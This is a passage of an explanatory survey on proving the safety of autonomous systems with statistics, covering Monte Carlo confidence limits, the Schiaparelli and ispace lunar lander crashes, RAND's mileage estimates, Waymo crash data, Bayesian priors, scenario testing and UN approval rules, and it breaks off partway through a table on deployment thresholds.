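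Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but not systematic errors in the model. They warn that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality, as the smart-home tests confirmed. For example, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) bounds the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, but has to assume that the simulator is close to the real robot.

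The survey calls for public sets of paired trials that report all four combinations of simulated and real passes and failures, with separate figures for routine scenes and those close to the pass mark. When a plausible simulator error could reverse a verdict, it recommends leaving the verdict open and considering more real tests. Running those tests where the simulator looks least reliable would use the budget well, but the sample would no longer be random. The tester would then have to weight the results to correct for how the tests were chosen, or keep a separate random set of real trials for the confidence limit.

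## Planetary landers that passed simulation and crashed

A Mars lander has to steer itself down because radio signals from Earth take minutes to reach it. Engineers can't compare its simulated landings with real ones, because nobody can reproduce the whole descent on Earth. Space engineers prefer to "test as you fly", but Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018) concede in *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* that this isn't completely possible for a Mars landing. Engineers can test a parachute in a wind tunnel or a camera from a helicopter, but they depend on simulation to find out how all the parts work together. Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018), in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing*, describe simulation as the only end-to-end version of a landing apart from the landing itself.

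### NASA's table of trials and failures

In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard (2010) explain how NASA uses simulated flights to check a rocket design, and they expect the method to work for other complex systems. In a Monte Carlo simulation, each trial draws new random values for the wind, the engines and other uncertain quantities. A typical requirement specifies a success probability and a consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a design that falls short of that probability. A consumer's risk of 10% is the same as 90% confidence.

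One common requirement is 99.865% success, which is the share of a bell curve that lies below three standard deviations above the mean. It allows a failure probability of 0.135%. If the plan allows no failures, the exact binomial limit gives

0.99865ⁿ ≤ 0.10, so n ≥ ln 0.10 / ln 0.99865 = 1,704.5, or 1,705 trials.

If the plan allows one failure, the probability of exactly one failure has to fit within the 10% as well:

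0.99865ⁿ + n · 0.00135 · 0.99865ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.10.

At 2,880 trials the two terms are 2.0% and 8.0%, so the design may fail once in 2,880 trials. Hanson and Beard's table continues in the same way:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest failure rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,705 | 0% |
| 1 | 2,880 | 0.035% |
| 2 | 3,941 | 0.051% |
| 10 | 11,410 | 0.088% |

A design must have an observed failure rate well below 0.135% to pass, especially in a short test. A short test therefore rejects many good designs, a danger NASA calls the producer's risk.

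Engineers also use these numbers to decide how strong to make each part. By the rule for sorted costs in the section on simulated robots, after 1,705 trials they can be 90% confident that at least 99.865% of flights will not exceed the highest load in those trials.

### Random variation and model error

Hanson and Beard distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from quantities that change at random from flight to flight, such as wind gusts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from quantities that have one true value the engineers don't know, such as how strongly the air turns the rocket's nose.

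Treating an unknown fixed value as if it changed on every flight can hide a bad design. Suppose one in 20 of the rockets a factory might build is unusually heavy, and a heavy rocket fails on 2% of flights while the others never fail. A simulation that picks a new rocket for each trial estimates a failure probability of 0.1%, which meets the requirement. But NASA will launch one rocket, and if it is heavy, its failure probability is 2%, about 15 times the permitted level.

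Hanson and Beard fix such quantities at demanding values and run a full set of trials for each. For example, they simulate a heavy, slow rocket in the coldest month, when its solid motor burns most slowly, and a light, fast one in summer. They also suggest varying the uncertain aerodynamic values one at a time to find which matter most.

This works only for uncertainties that the engineers have thought of. If the simulator leaves out a physical effect or has the wrong terrain, every trial has the same error, and running more trials doesn't remove it. Hanson and Beard recommend large numbers of trials only if the models are right, because "otherwise we are just playing with incorrect statistics".

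The risk that a simulator's models are wrong can easily be larger than the risk that its trials measure. The simulator for Schiaparelli, a European Mars lander, combined 11 groups of models, including those for the atmosphere, parachute and radar. If each group had an independent 99% chance of being accurate enough, there would be about a 10.5% chance that at least one was not. That is nearly 80 times the 0.135% failure probability in NASA's table, although a wrong model doesn't always cause a crash.

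### Schiaparelli's parachute

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing before a larger mission. It reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and crashed. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the findings of the inquiry board, which had help from NASA's landing experts.

ESA's team had checked the landing with a single end-to-end simulator and used Monte Carlo trials to set the design margins. The simulator's parachute model had two important faults. It assumed that the parachute's position as it began to fill depended on the capsule's orientation when it ejected the parachute, but NASA's experience showed no such connection. It also left out the way a parachute repeatedly widens and narrows at supersonic speeds, which makes its pull on the capsule surge. The board found that these surges alone could explain the violent swinging.

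The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule began to swing about two and a half times a second. Its rotation sensor soon saturated, meaning it reached the highest rate it could measure, and raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning steadily at that maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the capsule as nearly upside down.

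The engineers had expected the flag to clear after 15 milliseconds, which would have caused an error of about 2 degrees at 150 degrees per second. An error of 165 degrees would take about a second to build up at the same rate. Nobody had recorded the flag's real duration when ESA's contractor accepted the sensor, or tested how the sensor behaved in saturation after delivery.

The swinging soon died down, and the radar switched on about a minute after the parachute opened. It correctly measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's axis. To convert this distance to a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the capsule's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the software would have calculated an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres for a capsule hanging straight down at 3.7 kilometres.

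The software detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. But its designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and they knew that the capsule couldn't land without radar. After five seconds, the software therefore combined the radar reading with the wrong orientation, which produced a negative altitude. It then released the parachute and fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The capsule fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

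The parachute opened at Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, so the crash wasn't just an unlucky case among the conditions the team had simulated. The board concluded that engineers should have expected rotation fast enough to saturate the sensor.

More trials in the same simulator might have saturated the sensor a few times, because some trials before launch had already exceeded 150 degrees per second. But the simulator lacked the surges that made such rates common. If its sensor model also cleared the saturation flag after the expected 15 milliseconds, the simulated capsule would probably have recovered and landed, and the trial would have counted as a pass. Thousands more trials could then have increased the team's confidence in the lander without revealing that it would crash.

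After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated the same parachute opening with its own detailed model, and saturation occurred in many trials. In the smart-home tests, a second simulator didn't help because it had the same blind spot as the first. JPL's model was more useful because JPL's engineers knew from wind-tunnel tests and earlier Mars flights how violently such parachutes behave. A real test would have helped only in the right conditions. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the board thought that test would also have missed the problem because it was subsonic.

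Tolker-Nielsen writes that if one model isn't representative enough, the results of the Monte Carlo analysis "become meaningless". That is slightly overstated, since the trials can still expose faults in other parts of the system, but they can't support a 99% success claim for the whole landing. The board recommended changing each parameter by a fixed amount to find the most influential ones, then simulating the worst plausible combination of them. For the next mission, it also suggested replacing the simulated parachute with a simple force that swings in strength and direction. This force is unrealistic, but it lets engineers check whether the software can cope with more violent motion than their best model predicts.

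The board also wanted the software to reject impossible results, such as a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. It believed the craft might still have landed safely with its onboard equipment after the saturation.

The board concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the flag had cleared after 15 milliseconds, and that the other causes "would probably never have been identified". ESA would then have had a successful landing and a seriously wrong parachute model in its simulator, and it planned to base the next mission's parachute model on this one.

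### The cliff on ispace's route

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, but its software estimated the altitude as zero when it was still about five kilometres above the surface. Descending the rest of the way at one metre per second would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

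ispace (2023) traced the error to a cliff about three kilometres high at the rim of a crater. As the lander crossed it, the ground dropped away and the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, as the newsletter Moon Monday also noted. But a filter in the software rejected any altitude that was too far from the software's own estimate. It treated the jump as a sensor fault and shut out the sensor's later readings as well. The engineers had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke.

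Both landers' software mishandled a conflict between an accurate sensor reading and a wrong estimate. Schiaparelli's software combined the two, while ispace's discarded the reading. The designers of both landers had planned for a faulty altitude sensor but not for a faulty estimate.

The company had changed the landing site after its critical design review, the formal check of a finished design, ended in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations before the flight but concluded afterwards that they didn't adequately include the terrain along the route to the new site.

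ispace would have learned almost nothing about the cliff from more trials with the same terrain. After 1,705 trials without a failure, the company could have claimed a failure probability below 0.135% at 90% confidence, but only for a landscape that the lander wasn't going to cross. With the right terrain, a few trials might have been enough, because a cliff on the planned route appears in every trial, while a rare gust of wind may appear in one in a thousand. Whether the filter rejects the reading could still depend on the exact path and the error in the estimate, but the effect of a three-kilometre jump would probably show up in a few trials.

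The late change of site also matters for deciding when an approval should expire. Tuan and Sanyal's proposed certificate for software agents lapses when the agent's code, underlying model or rules change. A lander can also need new tests when its route changes, even if its software stays the same.

ispace promised to widen its simulations for later missions. Its second lander also crashed, in June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reported that the company had found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor. Correcting one known omission in a simulator doesn't show that there are no others.

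### Landers that arrived safely

Simulation also played a large part in successful landings. NASA's Mars 2020 mission landed the Perseverance rover in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. The crater has cliffs, dunes and boulder fields, and NASA had originally considered it too dangerous for a landing. In JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019), Al Chen, the head of the landing team, put the odds of landing at a good location at about 85% without a new navigation system and around 99% with it.

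The Mars 2020 Lander Vision System photographs the ground during the descent, matches the pictures to a stored map, and moves the landing point by up to 600 metres to avoid hazards. According to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*, the team had identified the hazards from orbital images before launch. Johnson (2021), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, lists operating limits, including terrain height that varies by less than 150 metres and a sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon. A similar terrain limit for ispace's lander would have drawn attention to a three-kilometre cliff.

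NASA's Mars programme requires at least two complete simulations of a landing. For Perseverance, one simulator produced the official predictions, and Burkhart and colleagues used another to check them. They also required models of devices such as thrusters and rotation sensors to match test data. This kind of check could have exposed how long Schiaparelli's warning flag stayed on. Johnson also describes tests with real flight hardware in the laboratory and tests in the field.

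In the field tests, a helicopter carried the navigation system over California deserts and imitated the descent to Mars. JPL counted the equivalent of 659 landings, but they came from 17 flights over six areas, so they amount to far fewer than 659 independent trials. The flights tested the camera and map-matching over real terrain in natural light, but not the parachute or the engines. The team used the results to check its models.

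Perseverance touched down within five metres of the point its navigation system had chosen, according to JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation*. This is good evidence that the navigation worked but weak evidence for the predicted 99% chance of success, because a lander with an 85% chance would usually have landed safely too. Confirming 99% from real landings alone, at a 10% consumer's risk, would take 230 successes in a row. Perseverance's was only the ninth successful landing on Mars, according to Way, Dutta and colleagues (2022) in *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*.

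Engineers learn much more about a simulator from a single flight if they compare the flight's measurements with the predicted ranges. In *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Post-Flight Performance Assessment*, Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues did this for InSight, a NASA lander that reached Mars in November 2018. Between launch and landing, the team simulated 8,001 landings at each of four atmospheric dust levels. Only one failed, in a global dust storm. For each of the other three levels, the upper limit on the simulated failure probability is about 0.03% at 90% confidence. The team more cautiously estimated the overall chance of a safe landing at about 99%.

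InSight landed safely, but its descent differed from the simulations. Its peak deceleration was slightly above the predicted maximum. It landed more than 35 seconds early, close to the edge of the predicted range, and over 10 kilometres from the centre of the predicted landing area. During entry it began to roll one way and then reversed, which had never happened in the simulations. When Maddock and colleagues put the recorded rotation into the simulator, the predicted landing point moved close to the real one. They think the cause of the roll will probably remain unknown, because InSight carried no instruments to measure the air around it.

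InSight's simulator therefore also had a model error, which none of its 32,004 simulated landings had revealed. The lander survived partly because its design included a safety margin, which Schiaparelli's rotation sensor lacked. InSight's peak deceleration was just over 8 g (eight times Earth's gravity), and its design limit was 13 g.

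## Approving self-driving cars from miles, scenarios and simulation

Unlike a Mars lander, a self-driving car can be tested in real conditions before it is approved for general use. Developers can put test cars on public roads, with trained drivers ready to take over, and count the crashes. But human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that test cars would have to drive an enormous distance to show that their death rate is as low.

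### How RAND arrived at 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out that distance for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They treat each mile as a trial that fails if someone dies. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If nobody dies during the test, the exact binomial method gives the distance needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a car's rate is no higher:

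(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

Estimating the death rate takes far longer than setting a limit on it. As with the simulated crashes at the intersection, the precision depends on the number of failures. Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need 400 years to drive the necessary 8.8 billion miles.

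Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a true 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

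The last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the car's death rate were only 5% below the human rate, the test would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), so a car that matched human drivers in one decade might not match them in the next.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show that self-driving cars are safe before release. They recommend adding other methods, including simulation, but warn that some uncertainty will remain even then.

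In December 2025, Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a system safety mailing list. Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow a car into mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 is already in mass operation. Strigini compared the problem to certifying airliners. Most large airliners have been safe, but the regulator has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

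### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the US, has now driven about 275 million miles, the distance required by the shortest of RAND's tests for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

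But at least one person died in a crash during those miles. In September 2025, a Waymo was turning into a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. RAND's rate counts every death, whoever was at fault. With one death, the distance needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. If this was the only death in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1.7 per 100 million. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers the whole country, including rural roads and freeways.

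The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as known, the exact 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Self-driving companies have to report minor scrapes that most people would never report to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and counted only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That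 is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a range of about 60% to 76% when only chance is taken into account. The judgements about which crashes to count are another source of error, but only a large error would change the conclusion, because at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

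The average combines results that differ widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits. During the study, Waymo didn't drive without a human driver on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. These empty trips could make injury rates look better than the driving alone would justify, though they don't affect crash counts in the same way.

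The lack of freeway miles soon mattered, because millions of safe miles on city streets can't show whether a car will recognise a closed freeway lane. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. A year later, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". There were no collisions or injuries, but similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective action.

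Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who points out that Waymo's cars and software keep changing. The 271 million miles combine old and new versions, so the current version has a much shorter record. Outsiders know even less about Waymo's Chinese rival Apollo Go. It announced 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data, according to Understanding AI.

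### Counting evidence from before the first mile

RAND's calculation uses only how far a car has driven and whether anyone died. Strigini considers this unrealistic because no developer would put a car on the road without first taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues combine that earlier confidence with road test results.

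The method is Bayesian. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the car's possible death rates, and updates it with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible rate. Few assessors could defend a prior that detailed, and if the test produces few or no deaths, the details they invented can determine the result.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to make statements they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its safety goal." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

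In the paper's example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior assumes that a car meeting the goal only just meets it. It also assigns the other 10% to a car only slightly more dangerous than human drivers. A far more dangerous car would probably kill someone during the test and give itself away, while a slightly more dangerous one could easily get through. The confidence after n miles without a death is

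0.9 · (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [0.9 · (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

Of 1,000 car designs that fit this prior, 900 meet the goal and 100 are slightly too dangerous. About 893 of the 900 and about 47 of the 100 would complete 69 million miles without a death. Of these 940 designs, 893, or 95%, meet the goal.

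The required distance depends strongly on the assessor's confidence before the test:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death | Chance that a slightly too dangerous car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence relies mostly on the earlier evidence, because the road test would pass nearly half of the cars that are slightly too dangerous. One who starts with 95% doesn't need the road test. Strigini acknowledges that confidence after a test "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

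Assessors who use this method must therefore state their prior explicitly, but they can still disagree about it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests a possible source for the first figure. Many cars have a simple backup system that can bring them to a safe stop. If it doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it with established methods, then look up how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without a failure can also raise the assessor's confidence.

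An assessor who uses evidence from simulation has to allow for the simulator being wrong. Suppose the assessor would be 99% confident in the car if the simulator were accurate, but is only 90% confident that it is. The assessor can then justify a prior confidence in the car of about 89%, because 0.99 × 0.90 is 0.891. More simulated miles could raise the 99% figure, but not the assessor's 90% confidence in the simulator.

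If a death occurs during the test, the required distance also depends on the lowest death rate that any car could achieve. The paper's example sets this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a burst tyre on a highway. By the paper's theorem, one death would then raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. Under the least favourable prior in that case, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

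But a car in city traffic can't prevent every death, as the motorcyclist's crash showed. If the floor were just below the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, one death would raise the requirement to about 496 million miles instead. An assessor should therefore set the floor before the test and justify it as carefully as the 90%.

The 2020 paper also extends the method to new software and new cities. The assessor states how confident they are that the failure rate will be no higher after the change, and the method again uses the least favourable prior. This addresses Reimer's objection better than adding up miles from every version, but the assessor needs evidence for that confidence, and a promise that the update improves the car wouldn't be enough.

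### Why scenario tests need a statistical foundation

Ordinary driving produces few dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in or a child running into the road, so developers prefer to test them deliberately. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this approach has no sound rule for when to stop testing and no estimate of the remaining risk.

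Engineers often stop testing when they have covered enough of the possible situations. But variables such as speed and distance are continuous, so engineers have to divide them into steps, and the choice of steps is arbitrary. Ten variables have about 9.8 million combinations if each has five settings, and 10 billion if each has ten. Running 9.8 million different tests would cover every combination in the first case but only about 0.1% in the second.

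Testing a car in every combination of scenario conditions doesn't measure how safe it is. If the car passes one trial in each combination, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability within any single combination is still 95%. The pass rate for the whole set also weights every combination equally, even though some are more common on the road than others.

Scenario tests aren't always the best way to find faults. In this example, a tester can run 10,000 scenarios, either drawn at random from real driving or split evenly across 100 categories. Each column describes a different car with one fault.

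| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving | 0.1% | 20% |
| Failure probability in that situation | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that random tests miss the fault | 37% | 14% |
| Chance that the categories miss the fault | 0.003% | 90% |

Testing by category works very well for the first fault because it includes the rare situation 100 times, while random driving would include it about ten times. It works badly for the second fault because it tests the common situation 100 times instead of about 2,000, even though this fault causes twice as many failures on the road.

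The number of faults a test finds is a poor guide to how much safer the car becomes. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams, who studied large IBM software systems and found that more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing many of those faults could improve reliability less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

To estimate the remaining risk, a tester can weight each category's failure probability by its share of real driving, as with the delivery robot in clear weather and fog. Importance sampling can correct for uneven sampling within a category. Both steps require good estimates of how often each situation occurs, and Zhao and colleagues point out that new roads and roadworks keep changing these frequencies.

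They also suggest a test of the simulator itself. It passes if its estimate of the failure probability is close enough to an estimate from the road. In their example, a "failure" is a near miss, and the two estimates must be within 2 percentage points of each other at 95% confidence:

| Test | Near misses | Rate | Chance of being within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scenarios on the road | 17 | 3.4% | |
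| 2,000 in the simulator | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 in the simulator | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 in an improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes the test, and the developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in it, which produce 1,415 near misses. That is a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. Since the test allowed an error of 2 percentage points, a cautious upper limit for the rate on the road is about 5%.

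The procedure lets the developer add simulated trials and repeat the check until the simulator passes. Each repeat is another opportunity for a poor simulator to pass by chance, as it is when an agent is tested repeatedly.

Zhao and colleagues also stress that a small road test will usually contain no serious crashes, so a simulator that produces none will appear to agree with reality whether or not it is accurate. After 500 road scenarios without a crash, the true crash probability could still be 0.6% per scenario. They therefore want evidence about the simulator's physics and how its developers built it, as well as matching results. Their models are a proof of concept, and they leave the full Bayesian treatment of simulator error to later work.

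### Billions of simulated miles and the question of coverage

By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on public roads, according to the 2020 paper on operational testing. If 10 billion simulated miles without a death were equivalent to real ones, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 1/36 of the human rate. That would meet RAND's requirement many times over.

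Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, objected in October 2026 that billions of simulated miles prove little without a coverage criterion, a rule for deciding whether the tests include enough of the conditions that matter. For example, a billion simulated miles of light traffic on dry roads would provide no evidence about how a car would handle a police officer directing traffic around a closed lane.

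A coverage criterion would expose that gap if someone had put closed lanes on the list, but it would miss any condition left off. It also wouldn't give the probability of failure. A tester needs coverage to show which conditions the trials include, random trials within those conditions to calculate a limit, and real driving data to weight the results.

Developers still have good reasons to use simulation. Some tests are too dangerous for public roads, and no road test could last long enough to cover every combination of weather, traffic and human error. Simulation also lets developers repeat a dangerous situation after every software update, when miles driven on earlier versions become less relevant. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company, calls simulation "the core of any credible safety case" in Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles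 published*.

Sifakis's objection applies when a company offers the number of simulated miles as evidence of safety in itself, so it doesn't undermine any of these uses. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, rather than mileage alone to judge whether each software version is safe enough to release. It says it later checks that judgement against its crash statistics.

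### What the new rules ask for

Regulators are now adopting the safety case too. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The UN's vehicle regulators adopted it at their session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets out harmonised international requirements, and China has its own standard, GB 44721-2026.

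The global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet what UN News (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria".

The draft relies on a safety case "rather than prescribing a single, bright-line performance metric", according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley. A result such as "at most 1% failures at 95% confidence" is therefore not enough for approval by itself.

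This flexibility makes sense for a car that must handle thousands of situations, but it leaves more for the approval authority to judge. One manufacturer might support a 1% limit with 299 failure-free trials at 95% confidence, and another with 459 at 99%. Both claims can be correct, but to compare them the authority needs the confidence level, the number of trials, the conditions they came from and an allowance for simulator error.

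Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* argues that Regulation 185 requires proof of coverage across the car's operational design domain and doesn't accept miles driven as evidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in this reading. Even if it is right about mileage totals, the companion global regulation includes road tests as one of its three kinds of testing, so a car that had covered every scenario on a list would still have to be tested in unscripted traffic.

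ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a new specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for deciding whether a simulator is trustworthy. Highways News reports that the method covers how the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The results can support an application under Regulation 185 but don't replace the regulation's own requirements.

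The lander crashes show why all three matter. Schiaparelli's parachute model performed badly, and better development records might have exposed the untested assumption about the warning flag from the lander's sensor. ispace's mistake was in how it used its simulations, which didn't match its lander's new route. A car company could make the same mistake by using a simulator checked only against city streets to approve its cars for freeways.

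According to Connected Automated Driving, the UN rules also include a duty to report critical and other significant events after approval, so that regulators can learn from cars already on the road. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock similarly called for rules that regulators would review and change as evidence came in. Event reports can reveal a problem long before it affects the crash statistics, as the incidents with cars in the closed freeway lanes did in California.

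## Turning a confidence limit into a deployment decision

The basic rule is to deploy an agent if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability is no higher than the acceptance threshold, p*. A tester who follows this rule can falsely accept an agent whose true failure probability is above p*, or falsely reject one whose true failure probability is below it. The confidence level limits the probability of false acceptance, but not of false rejection.

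Suppose p* is 5% and the confidence level is 95%. The shortest possible test has 59 trials, and the agent must pass them all. An agent that fails 5% of the time does so with a probability of 4.8%, which is within the permitted error rate. But an agent that fails only 1% of the time, five times better than required, has just a 55% chance of passing (0.99⁵⁹). A longer test that allows a few failures is much fairer to good agents:

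| Trials | Failures allowed | A 5% agent passes | A 2% agent passes | A 1% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 70% | 96% |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting, because moving down it after each failure would raise the rate of false acceptance, as repeated checks do in real trials.

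Researchers often pay less attention to false rejection (rejecting a reliable system) than to approving an unreliable one. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026), for example, approves a landing controller only if there is at least a 95% probability that it meets the requirement. The paper leaves false rejection for later work because approving an unreliable controller may do more harm. That is reasonable for a lander, but rejecting a good self-driving car leaves more of the driving to people, who may crash more often.

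### Setting the threshold

One way to choose p* is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of a failure and R the cost of not using an agent that would have succeeded. If the agent fails with probability p, using it costs pF on average, and not using it costs (1 − p)R. These are equal when

p* = R/(F + R).

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives this formula for approvals in manufacturing. If a robot saves $10 on each successful trip and a failure costs $990, p* is 1%.

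The formula applies to a single use, but the total harm also depends on the number of uses. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that an agent with a failure probability of 0.5% will fail about five times in 1,000 actions and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. An operator who can tolerate an average of one failure per 1,000 actions needs a p* of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure. An operator who wants a 90% chance of no failures in 1,000 actions needs a p* of about 0.01%, which takes about 28,400 trials without a failure.

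The threshold also depends on what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose a delivery robot has completed 299 trials without a failure, so the upper limit on its failure probability is 1%. Three organisations want to use it, and a failure means it loses its cargo.

| Use | Trips per year | Losses per year at the limit | What happens without the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office post | 500 | 5 | Staff collect their own post |
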